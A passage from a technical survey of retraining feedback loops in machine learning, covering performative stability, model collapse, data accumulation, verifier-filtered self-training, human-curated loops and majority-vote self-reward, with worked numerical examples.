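It would not apply to a language model anyway, because stable mixtures are only guaranteed to exist when the loss is convex, and a language model's loss is not. Farina and Perdomo prove that with a non-convex loss, every mixture can be far from stable. In one example, each model is a number θ between 0 and 1, the outcome z always equals the deployed model's θ, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², which falls as the forecast θ gets further from the outcome. Every model has a loss of 1 on its own data, so every mixture has an average loss of 1. But on the data any mixture produces, either θ = 0 or θ = 1 would have a loss of at most 3/4.

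### Which premises hold for language models

A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters. Strong convexity would require a single best setting of the parameters, but swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the parameters and leaves every prediction the same.

Measuring the response in predictions helps only partly. If the model gives the correct next word a probability p, its loss is −log p, and the slope of this loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, whereas Mofakhami and colleagues need the slope to have a maximum. Expressing the prediction as log-odds would keep the slope below 1, but the curvature, which keeps successive refits close together, would then shrink as the model became more confident. For a choice between two words, the curvature is p(1 − p), which is only about 0.001 when p is 0.999.

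The distribution map is also a doubtful premise, because it requires that deploying the same model twice produce the same data. Text on the web accumulates from many models, and people change their habits as they use them, so the data also depend on what came before. When the data come directly from the model, the effect of a small change in its probabilities depends on how it picks words. If it picks each word at random according to those probabilities, the data change smoothly. If it always picks the most probable word, its answer can change abruptly when a different word becomes the most probable.

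In the simplest loop, which Hardt works out exactly, a language model trains only on its own text. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the training data, so a perfect refit returns the model that wrote the text. Every model is therefore stable, however bad it is, and retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by a factor of 1. With finite samples, each round also adds a random error that later rounds do nothing to reduce. Adding outside text would bring the factor below 1, so distances between models would shrink with each round.

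A developer can build a loop that meets the premises by training only a small part of the system. Gao and colleagues did this with a router that chooses whether a fixed language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers a question in a fast or a slow mode. The router samples a mode for each of five attempts at a question. The mode used in the attempt with the highest utility (correctness minus a small penalty for length) becomes the label for the router's next fit. The router uses only five features of the question, gives each mode at least a 10% chance, and is trained with a penalty on large parameters.

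Near the stable point, the refitted router moved by about 0.066 per unit of change in the deployed router, so each round of retraining removed more than 90% of the remaining distance. The average utility at the stable point was 0.500, compared with 0.483 for a router that chose each mode half the time.

But the stable router did much worse than always choosing the slow mode would have. On the grade-school mathematics questions, the slow mode had an average utility of 0.713 and the fast mode 0.113. The stable router sent only 56% of attempts to the slow mode, for a utility of 0.452. The penalty on large parameters probably explains much of the gap, because it gives the loss the curvature that convergence requires but also keeps the router close to an even split.

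When a model repeatedly revises its own text, it forms a loop without any training, and the text often settles quickly. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each, always starting from its previous version. At temperature 0, where the model picks the most probable words, every abstract at some point came back unchanged, after 2.6 revisions on average. At the default temperature, which makes word choice more random, 94% did, after an average of 4.7. In the default runs, the edits shrank by about 60% per revision until only small changes were left.

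The model sometimes changed an abstract that it had returned unchanged in an earlier revision. In the tenth revision, it altered 44% of the abstracts at the default setting and 8% at temperature 0. The instructions to leave already optimal sentences alone and avoid unnecessary paraphrase also encouraged the model to stop making changes. With a prompt that asked for a bolder rewrite each time, the abstracts might never settle.

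Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the original, first and last versions of ten abstracts and preferred the last one every time. It also gave all the versions full marks for technical fidelity. No human expert checked these verdicts, and Gemini may have preferred the last versions because both models favor the same style. The experiment also doesn't test for a contraction. That would require starting from different drafts of the same abstract and measuring whether the revisions grew more alike.

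## The data that the model does not influence

The convergence theorem applies only when the data respond weakly to the model, but feedback is often strong. For example, a video site features the videos it predicts people will watch longest, and a video's placement may affect its watch time more than its quality does. Hardt proves that retraining can still converge in such a loop if the training target contains a stable signal, a part that does not depend on the model.

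### Converging despite strong feedback

Suppose that once a model with predictions f is in use, the average outcome for each item is

α·f* + b·f

Here f* is the stable signal, α is its strength and b is the feedback strength. For the video site, f* might be a video's quality. The developer refits the model with squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. For an item with average outcome m, the new prediction p minimises (p − m)² + δp², which gives p = m/(1 + δ). Each round of retraining therefore gives

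f_new = (α·f* + b·f)/(1 + δ)

Using the model may also change how often each item appears. This doesn't matter as long as no item disappears, because the refit finds the best prediction for each item separately.

Without a penalty, the fixed point is α·f*/(1 − b). Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by b, so retraining converges only if b is between −1 and 1. A penalty of δ reduces this factor to b/(1 + δ) and moves the fixed point to α·f*/(1 + δ − b). However large b is, retraining converges if δ is greater than b − 1.

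In a simple example, two videos have stable signals worth 4 and 2 minutes, and b is 3, so each predicted minute adds three minutes of watching. Without a penalty, predictions that start at 4 and 2 grow to 16 and 8, then to 52 and 26. With a penalty of δ = 4, they converge to 2 and 1. The first video correctly gets twice the prediction of the second, but people now watch the videos for 10 and 5 minutes, five times as long as predicted. Hardt's theorem therefore guarantees the direction of the predictions (the proportions between them) but little about their size. Even when b is below 1 and the predictions come true, feedback inflates them. With b = 0.5 and no penalty, they settle at 8 and 4 minutes, and half of each comes from feedback.

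The penalised model isn't performatively stable for the original loss, because refitting without the penalty would change it. The only stable predictions for that loss are −2 and −1 minutes, which are impossible watch times and put the videos in the wrong order, so the penalised model is more useful here than the stable one.

A site that needs only a ranking can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment, which stops the feedback from compounding. Let φ be the angle between the predictions and the signal, so that φ is zero when they are proportional. If the signal has the same fixed size, each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most b/(α + b). When b is nine times α, predictions that start out unrelated to the signal (φ = 90°) come within 5° of it in at most 30 rounds.

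Two updates are enough to calculate b. Subtracting one update from the next cancels the signal, so each change in the predictions is b/(1 + δ) times the previous change. In the code-review example, retraining moved the prediction from 40 minutes to 26 and then to 19. The changes are −14 and −7, so b is 0.5. The signal is then 26 − 0.5 × 40 = 6 minutes, and the stable prediction is 6/(1 − 0.5) = 12 minutes. Ordinary retraining took 12 rounds to get close to that value.

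This shortcut assumes that the signal and the feedback stay the same. If the signal had risen to 7 minutes before the second refit, the predictions would have been 40, 26 and 20, and the same calculation would have given 15.5 minutes instead of the correct 14.

### When the ranking is wrong

Even the ranking can be wrong if feedback is stronger for some items than for others. Suppose two videos have qualities of 1.0 and 0.9, and b is 0.5 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Retraining without a penalty converges to 1.0/0.5 = 2.0 and 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, so the worse video ranks higher. A penalty above 0.5 would correct the order here, but the developer would have to know that in advance. Applying the two-update method to each video separately would recover both signals if the developer could measure each video's average outcome precisely enough.

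The stable signal may also measure something other than quality. A misleading title that keeps people watching adds to the signal just as quality does, provided its effect doesn't depend on the model's prediction. As with graders who prefer long answers, retraining would settle on the same wrong result from every starting point, and only a reference evaluation of quality would reveal the error.

### Outside text in a language model's training data

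For a language model, the stable signal is text from outside the loop. Let P* be the next-word probabilities in that text, P those of the current model, and g the share of the next training set that the current model writes. With unlimited data, an ideal refit returns the probabilities of the mixture:

P_new = (1 − g)·P* + g·P

Subtracting P* from both sides shows that each round multiplies the model's error, P − P*, by g. If the model writes 90% of the data in every round, the error falls tenfold in about 22 rounds. If it writes all of the data, g is 1 and the error never changes, as in the earlier loop without outside text.

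Developers often keep old data. Suppose each round adds new text to a pool and the next model trains on the whole pool. The current model already matches the pool's probabilities, so adding more of its own text doesn't change them. Only new outside text does, and each round's outside text is a smaller fraction of the total as the pool grows. Hardt shows that if each round adds the same amount of text, 10% of it from outside, the error after t rounds shrinks in proportion to t^−0.1. Cutting the error to a tenth takes on the order of ten billion rounds. If the first pool is as large as one round's additions, about 76% of the original error remains after 22 rounds.

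The outside share can vary between rounds, but its values over all rounds must add up to infinity to remove all of the original error. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives an example that meets this condition and one that doesn't. Outside shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove all of the error, while shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast and leave half of it forever.

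### What sampling error adds

Hardt's analysis of language models does not account for the finite size of real training sets. With a finite training set, a model that trains only on its own text no longer stays the same.

In the simplest case, a developer repeatedly fits a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to 100 samples drawn from the previous fit. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance averages the squared distances from the sample mean. The sample mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does, so this estimate is on average 1% too low. After 100 rounds, the expected variance falls to about 37% of its original value.

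Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes this bias, and the expected variance then stays constant. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance still goes to zero in every run. Repeated bets can behave the same way. If each bet multiplies a gambler's money by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the average over all gamblers stays the same. But a win and a loss leave a gambler with 75% of the original sum, so nearly everyone goes broke while a few become very rich. With 100 samples and the unbiased estimate, the variance in a typical run falls by about 1% a round.

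Words disappear in a similar way. Once a word is missing from one round's sample, a model that only copies word frequencies never produces it again. Suresh and colleagues prove that a word that occurred m times in the original data has at least a 1 − e^(−m/k) chance of surviving k rounds. For a word that occurred 1,000 times, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is at least 63%. For a word that occurred once, the guaranteed chance of surviving ten rounds is only about 10%. They conclude that forgetting takes a long time in these simple models because real datasets are large. But the guarantee is still weak for a fact that only three web pages mention, however large the web is.

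Outside data counteract the sampling error, but if the outside share and the sample size stay constant, the model keeps fluctuating around P*. If 10% of each training set comes from outside, the squared errors of successive rounds add up to about five times the squared error of a single fit (1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3). Zenil and colleagues show that the error vanishes in their model if the outside shares add up to infinity and the number of samples grows fast enough that its product with the outside share goes to infinity.

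### The dispute over model collapse

Researchers studied these loops in language and image models before the theory took this form. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) asked when a model that trains on its own outputs amplifies a bias in its data. They linked amplification to whether the outputs behave like samples from the training data.

For example, suppose the doctor is a man in 60% of the sentences about a doctor in the training text. A model that samples from its own probabilities will keep this share at 60% on average. Many systems generate text at a lower temperature, which makes likely outputs even more likely. At a temperature of 0.3, a probability of 60% becomes 79%, and if the next model learns this share and generates at the same temperature, 79% becomes 99%. Outside text limits the drift but doesn't remove the bias. If half of each training set is outside text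 with the original 60%, the share of men in the training data settles at about 79%. Hardt's result for mixtures doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the generated text follows the model's own probabilities.

The term "model collapse" comes from work first released in 2023. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare events, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They then prompted it with each block of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) from the training set, collected its continuations as a new dataset of the same size, and fine-tuned the next model on that dataset.

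The paper reports perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34, which means that it was then as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. When later rounds included no original data, the models lost some performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" according to the paper. When every round included a random 10% of the original data, the models got only slightly worse. Later generations produced more text that was very likely under the first model, but also some that the first model would never have produced.

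Generating the text with beam search probably contributed to the loss of variety. The search followed the five most probable partial continuations at each step, so the new dataset overrepresented what the model already considered likely.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied image models in three kinds of loop. One used only generated images, another added generated images to a fixed set of real ones, and the third added new real images in every round. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), only the third avoided degradation. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that without enough fresh real data in each generation, the quality or diversity of future models is "doomed" to decrease.

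Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful result in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data*. They proved that retraining on a mixture of real and generated data is stable if the first model is good enough and the generated share is small enough. If the first model fits the real data perfectly, their condition allows any amount of generated data smaller than the amount of real data, and it allows less for a worse model. They confirmed the stability in experiments with small photographs and pictures of faces. Their condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and in Hardt's idealised model any constant share of outside data is enough.

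### Why replacing and accumulating data give different results

Most of these experiments kept the dataset the same size and replaced old generated data with new. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. In each round, the current model generated a new dataset as large as the original. The next model trained either on that dataset alone or on all the data so far, including the original stories.

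They also analysed a linear model that learns from its own noisy predictions. The table gives this model's expected error as a multiple of the first model's error. It also gives the test loss of a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters, whose loss started at 1.82.

| Training data in each round | Linear model, round 10 | Linear model, round 100 | GPT-2 loss, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest generated dataset only | 10 | 100 | 2.39 |
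| Latest model's output, in a dataset that grows each round | 2.9 | 5.2 | 2.18 |
| All data so far, including the original | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.74 |

When new data replace old, each model keeps all the error of the one before and adds its own, so the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When data accumulate, the batch from round i is only 1/i of the pool at that point. Its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The original data have to stay in the pool for the error to remain bounded. If the latest model instead generates an entirely new dataset as large as the pool, its noise adds 1/i to the squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, though slowly.

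The GPT-2 results follow the same order. The accumulating models trained for more steps on a larger dataset in each round, which probably explains why their loss fell below 1.82. Temperature affected the loss much more than dataset size did. When stories generated at a temperature of 0.3 replaced the old data, the loss reached 5.82 in round 4 and 9.85 in round 10, compared with 2.91 in round 10 at a temperature of 1. When stories generated at 0.3 were added to the old data instead, the loss was only 1.75 in round 4. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment came from outside the loop but not from people.

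Accumulation worked less well with images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the test error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in broad features such as gender, but lost details such as glasses.

Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean an error that grows without limit. They point out that the error levelled off in one experiment where Alemohammad and colleagues let generated data accumulate, although that team described fixed real data as only delaying the decline. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) counts such levelling off as mitigation, because the later models remain worse than the first. It reports that no known method completely prevents degradation in a closed loop without outside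 knowledge. A bounded error may be enough for a developer who wants to avoid disaster, but not for one who hopes that each generation will improve on the last.

Accumulation also looks far worse in Hardt's analysis than in these experiments, because he asks how fast a loop corrects an error that its first model already had. A large pool dilutes each new batch, which limits the harm from noise in generated text but also limits how much fresh outside text can help. Gerstgrasser and colleagues started with only original data, so the only old error they had to correct was that of the first fit.

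The very slow correction depends on each round adding the same amount of data. Training sets have grown faster than that, from 2 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 2 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. If a developer had made this jump by adding 13 trillion tokens to a pool of 2 trillion, with 10% of the new tokens coming from outside, that round would have removed about 9% of the error.

### Newer results

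Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, set out to explain the inconsistent experiments with a bound on the error after i rounds. The part of the bound that accumulates over rounds is proportional to (1 − (1 − a)^i)/a, where a is the share of real data. This factor is close to i and keeps growing when there is almost no real data, but it never exceeds 10 when 10% of the data is real. A bounded error can still be large. In experiments with diffusion models, which generate images or other data by gradually removing noise, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that 10% fresh data was too little to stop errors from building up and spreading the distribution out.

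Generated data can also do harm within a single round. *Context Collapse* (2026), a review, describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, an effect called "strong model collapse". This is compatible with the bounded errors above. If a fixed share of the data is systematically wrong, adding more of the same mixture reduces random error but not systematic error.

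If developers could recognise all generated text, they could leave it out. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies how much this ability matters. In the paper's game, a generator sees valid sentences from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new valid ones, while an adversary may add the generator's own earlier outputs to the sentences it sees. The generator could protect itself from its own mistakes by ignoring every sentence it has produced before, but some of those sentences may be genuine examples that it needs.

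Whether replay matters depends on the guarantee. If a fixed number of examples is enough for every possible language, the same number is enough with replay, provided the generator restricts its outputs at first. If the required number may differ between languages, replay can make a solvable task impossible. The problem is worst when the generator must publish a whole language, because the adversary can then replay any sentence from it. The task can then be impossible even with finitely many candidate languages. This version is closest to releasing a language model, because the developer doesn't control which of the model's possible outputs end up on the web.

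Much of the generated text that a model trains on comes from other models. *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (Gao and Li, 2025) analyses a text model and an image model that train on each other's output. Each model's output loses variety even if the other model stays fixed, and loses it faster when both change. As the images for each caption become more alike, the text model gets sharper feedback and concentrates on fewer captions. Images for rare captions lose variety fastest. Adding random captions and users' own images from outside the loop prevents this collapse in variety.

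*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the analysis to any number of models. Whether such a network settles depends on how much generated data each model uses and on the cycles through which a model's errors return to it. Exchanging data also makes the models more alike. If two ideal models each take half of their training data from their own outside source and half from the other model, the difference between them shrinks to a third of the difference between the two sources. A developer who uses another company's model to check a loop may therefore get a less independent check than expected.

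## Filtering self-generated data

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They discard solutions that fail a test, keep the answers that raters prefer, or have another model remove the weak ones. Filtering can bring outside information into the training loop even when the model writes all of the data, so the model may improve without new human text. Filtering also changes what the model converges to over repeated rounds of training.

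### What repeated selection does

Image generators such as Midjourney show a user four images for each prompt and let the user pick one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged images, and later generators can train on them, so users influence future models without meaning to. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove that training generative models on their own outputs, after people have curated them, optimizes the models for human preferences.

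In their analysis, the current model produces K samples and a selector picks one, with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the sample's reward. The next model reproduces the picked samples perfectly. It gives an output x the probability

p_new(x) = p(x) · K · (average chance that x wins against K − 1 rivals)

where the rivals are other samples from the current model. An output becomes more common if it wins more than its fair share of 1/K, and no output can become more than K times as common in one round.

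Suppose 10% of a model's proofs are short, K is 2, and the selector picks the short proof in 75% of mixed pairs. If p is the share of short proofs, the next share is p² + 2p(1 − p) · 0.75, because either both proofs are short or the selector picks the short one from a mixed pair. The share rises from 10% to 14.5% after one round, 20.7% after two, 51% after five, and 95% after ten. Even a selector that picked the short proof in only 51% of mixed pairs would raise the share from 10% to 90% in about 220 rounds.

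When K is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r and rescales. After t rounds, the result matches RLHF with a KL penalty of λ = 1/t, so repeating the selection has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Ferbach and colleagues prove that in the limit only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same relative proportions as under the first model. The selector therefore determines which outputs survive, but only from among those the first model could produce.

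Outside data prevent this concentration, just as they limit the error in the unfiltered loops that Fu and colleagues studied. If half of each training set is the original proofs, the share of short proofs settles at about 17%.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on a model that generates small photographs in ten classes, with a classifier in place of the users. When the classifier favoured airplanes, they dominated the model's output within ten rounds. When it favoured images it could classify confidently, the classes still became increasingly unequal, because its confidence differed between classes. Using two real images for every selected one kept the classes roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

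### Exact checkers

An exact checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how close to this a verifier has to come. Suppose a share q of the generated answers is wrong, and the verifier accepts a share u of the right answers and a share v of the wrong ones. Right answers outnumber wrong ones among those accepted if (1 − q)u is greater than qv, which is the same as

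q < u/(u + v)

For a two-class problem with linear classifiers and unlimited data, the paper proves that a model trained on the accepted answers becomes perfect if the generator's error rate q is below this threshold and gets everything wrong if q is above it. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a threshold of 75%, so the trained model would become perfect even if the generator were wrong 70% of the time.

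The result depends on errors being scattered enough to cancel out. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that treating generated data as randomly mislabelled ignores how real generators make errors. If a model always answers 418 to 17 × 24, which is 408, sampling more answers will not correct the error.

Feng and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices from 200,000 examples. Its answers were within 1% of the correct values for 20% of new matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that close for 60% of matrices, but the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability was that close for only 19%. The model's probabilities therefore often failed to identify a good answer among its candidates.

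New models trained on as many as 10 million of the original model's answers did worse than the original when nobody checked the data. Filtering the answers with an exact check nearly doubled the accuracy. With 10 million examples, the new models still beat the original until the verifier let through roughly half of the wrong answers.

However, an exact checker does not control which problems the loop works on, so repeated selection can still favor easy ones. Suppose half of the problems that a model poses are easy and half are hard, and it solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Then 90% of the accepted solutions are to easy problems. If the next version poses problems in that proportion, it will solve 82% of them instead of 50%, and the version after that will solve 89%, even though the success rates on easy and hard problems have not changed.

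A checker also cannot determine whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. If a model introduces contradictory assumptions when translating a theorem into a formal language, any conclusion follows from them, so the checker will correctly accept a proof that has no bearing on the original theorem. Unit tests have the same weakness. If the tests for a sorting program check only that the output is in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Someone has to compare the formal statement or the tests with the original intention, and if a model does this, the loop again depends on an inexact verifier.

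### Verifiers with a bias

Many tasks have no exact checker. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries. They then had it summarise all the articles and compared ways of selecting from its summaries. Training on the eighth that best matched the professional summaries gave a better model than training on all the professional summaries. But selecting this way requires the professional summaries, which generated data are supposed to replace.

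A model that writes better summaries is not necessarily a better verifier of them. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but selecting the summaries to which Llama-3 assigned the highest probability worked about as well as selecting at random. Letting Llama-2 select from its own summaries worked better and improved on the original model. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 favoured examples that were easy to learn from, and that the additional articles brought in new information.

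Yi and colleagues analyse the effect of an imperfect verifier over many rounds of retraining. A model first estimates the coefficients of a linear relationship from a small amount of real data. In each later round, it generates data from its latest estimate, a verifier accepts or rejects each point, and the model refits to only the accepted points. The verifier uses its own coefficients, θ_c, which may differ from the true ones, and accepts points close enough to the values θ_c predicts.

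The paper proves that retraining converges to θ_c, which it calls the verifier's knowledge center. The verifier's strictness affects only how fast the model converges.

Early gains are possible because an estimate from little data contains a lot of random error. Rejecting points far from the verifier's predictions removes much of this error, though it also biases the estimate towards θ_c. At first, the reduction in random error can outweigh this bias. But the real data influence only the first estimate, so nothing in later rounds corrects the bias.

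Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's value is 11, and each round halves the distance to the verifier's value.

| Round | Estimate | Distance from the verifier's value | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Limit | 11 | 0 | 1 |

A developer who measured progress by agreement with the verifier would see improvement in every round, although the model was best in round 2. With a reference evaluation, the developer could stop at round 2 or look for a better verifier.

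Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, filtered by a verifier. Its final digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images, while the same loop without a filter degraded badly. Since the loop received no new real images, the improvement must have come from the verifier's knowledge.

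### When nobody sees the rejected cases

A verifier's bias is harder to discover if nobody learns how the rejected cases would have turned out. A bank finds out whether the applicants it accepts repay their loans, but not whether the applicants it rejects would have. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the right one as the parameter space allows, even if applicants do not react to the model.

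In their example, every applicant would repay. A feature x is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the rest. The model predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ may range from 0 to some maximum, and the bank accepts anyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%. Because θ cannot be negative, the model cannot give the larger group a probability above 50%. The best value is θ = 0, which gives everyone a probability of 50%, so the bank accepts them all.

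If θ starts slightly above 0, the bank rejects the larger group. It then sees only applicants with x = 1, all of whom repay, so the highest θ allowed fits their data best. With a maximum of 3, the model's loss on accepted applicants is only 0.05. Its loss on all applicants is 2.75, compared with 0.69 for θ = 0. The bank's evaluation is self-confirming because the model determines which applicants it is evaluated on.

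The same can happen in an improvement loop if a grading model rejects a valid but unusual method. Unless someone checks the discarded solutions, the next grader has no examples that would correct the mistake.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cautious way to use the rejected cases. The bank sets a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, then trains the model on an upper bound on the loss over that range. For a model of this kind, the resulting refit differs from one with complete information by an amount at most proportional to the share of rejected applicants times the average width of their ranges. In a simulated lending market, the method came close to retraining with complete information. The bank could get direct evidence by accepting a small random sample of the applicants whom the model would reject, though some of those loans would go bad.

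### Users whose preferences change

When people select the data, using the model may also shift their preferences towards what it produces. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, represent users' preferences as a list of weights on features such as tone or subject. Users tend to pick outputs with the features they prefer. After each round, these weights move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the model's output.

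If the loop trains only on selected outputs, the model can end up producing a single output that users prefer to all the alternatives. Any output can become the one that remains, and an early advantage can decide which does, much as the newspaper's first forecast decided whether the bank failed. Current users would approve of the result if surveyed, so a reference evaluation would need ratings from people who had not used the model, or ratings collected before the loop began.

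Wei and colleagues simulated this with a classifier and a generator of small photographs. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. But β was only 0.01, so after 20 rounds the initial preference still made up about 82% of the current one. These runs mainly show what selection does when preferences hardly change, although the paper reports the same kind of lock-in for other values of β.

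When 90% of each training set consisted of real images, the classes stayed close to equal from both starting preferences. Wei and colleagues prove that the loop has a single end point if the generated share is small enough. For the settings in this experiment, however, their bound allows only about one generated image in ten billion, so it cannot explain why 10% was safe.

The choice of outside data matters as well as the amount. In another run, Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to make up at least 8% of the output. They missed this target when half of the training data was real images spread evenly over all ten classes. They met it with a third real images when an algorithm chose which classes to add, though the total cost was similar because images of the four classes were more expensive.

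Some users may also select in bad faith. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) simulated attackers who selected images to pull a generator away from what its users wanted. They found that adding a limited amount of real data did not adequately defend against these attacks.

### Two models that train on each other's output

A model may also train on images or text that other people selected from the output of another company's model. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that each train on a mixture of real data, their own output and the other's output, some of it selected by users.

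The convergence theorem for a single model carries over with a stricter condition. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the values of εL/γ for the two models, where ε now measures how strongly a model's training data respond to changes in either model. The paper's condition simplifies to

3ρ₁ + ρ₂ < 1 and ρ₁ + 3ρ₂ < 1

If the models are alike, each ρ must be below 1/4, whereas a single model needs only ρ < 1. The 1/4 limit covers any order of retraining. If both models always retrain at the same time, ρ₁ + ρ₂ < 1 is enough. Adding real data lowers both values, which makes the condition easier to meet.

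Selecting more of a single model's training data according to users' preferences brings the model closer to those preferences. When there are two models, the change also affects the second model, whose output then affects the first. Zhang and colleagues give a small worked example in which this feedback reverses the intended effect. Their experiments are better evidence than this example, because retraining would never reach the example's fixed point. Deviations from it in one direction grow by a factor of 1.64 each time they pass through both models.

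In the main experiment, two models generated small photographs. A formula that rewarded warm colours simulated the first model's users, and one that rewarded cool colours simulated the second's. Each model trained on 8,000 images a round, half of them real and half selected. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images to the warm model's training set in every round, which raised the selected share from 50% to 60%. They compared the models after 54 rounds.

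When at most 30% of the warm model's generated images came from the cool model, the extra selection raised the warm model's score as intended. When the warm model depended more on the cool model, the extra selection lowered its score and raised the cool model's. This may be because the added images reduced the share of real photographs, and even the warmest images from a cool generator may be cooler than an ordinary photograph. When the models took 70% and 80% of their generated images from each other, both scores stayed low and extra selection made little difference.

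The rewards were easiest to maximise with images of almost a single colour, and the models produced such images in several settings. Zhang and colleagues therefore present the experiment as a stress test. It shows that more selection can backfire, but not how often this happens in practice.

Selection for one model can also harm the other. In a simulation with 24 parameters per model, more selection for the first model improved both models when the coupling between them was weak (0.2 on a scale up to 1). At a coupling of 0.9, it still improved the first model but made the second worse.

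A test with two small language models, both based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, found no such reversal. One model summarised articles, the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but each scored higher on the other task's inputs, as measured by its own reward. The summariser had trained on short texts but was evaluated on long articles, so its evaluation did not detect most of what the loop had changed.

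## Models that reward their own answers

Exact checkers, users and real data all bring outside information into a loop. A developer who has none of these can still let the model reward its own answers. In the most common method, the model answers each question many times, a program treats the most frequent answer as correct, and reinforcement learning makes that answer more likely. This relies on answers being right more often when they agree, which is true for many questions but not all.

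### What majority vote rewards

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a problem 60% of the time and the right answer 40%. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. Each round of training maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty of strength λ for moving away from the previous round's model. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that fully maximising this objective multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/λ). In practice, each round moves only part of the way.

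With λ = 1 and full steps, the odds of the wrong answer start at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and grow to 4.1, 11.1 and 30.1 over three rounds. The model then gives the wrong answer 97% of the time.

Now suppose the model's answers are split 60 to 40 on every problem in a set. The majority answer is right on 70% of the problems, and the minority answer is right on the other 30%.

| Round | Agreement with the majority | Accuracy where the majority is right | Accuracy where it is wrong | Overall accuracy |
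|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| 2 | 92% | 92% | 8% | 67% |
| 3 | 97% | 97% | 3% | 69% |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Overall accuracy rises because the majority answer is right more often than it is wrong. But it cannot exceed 70%, the accuracy the developer could have had from the start by sampling many answers and taking a vote. Training only makes the model give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting.

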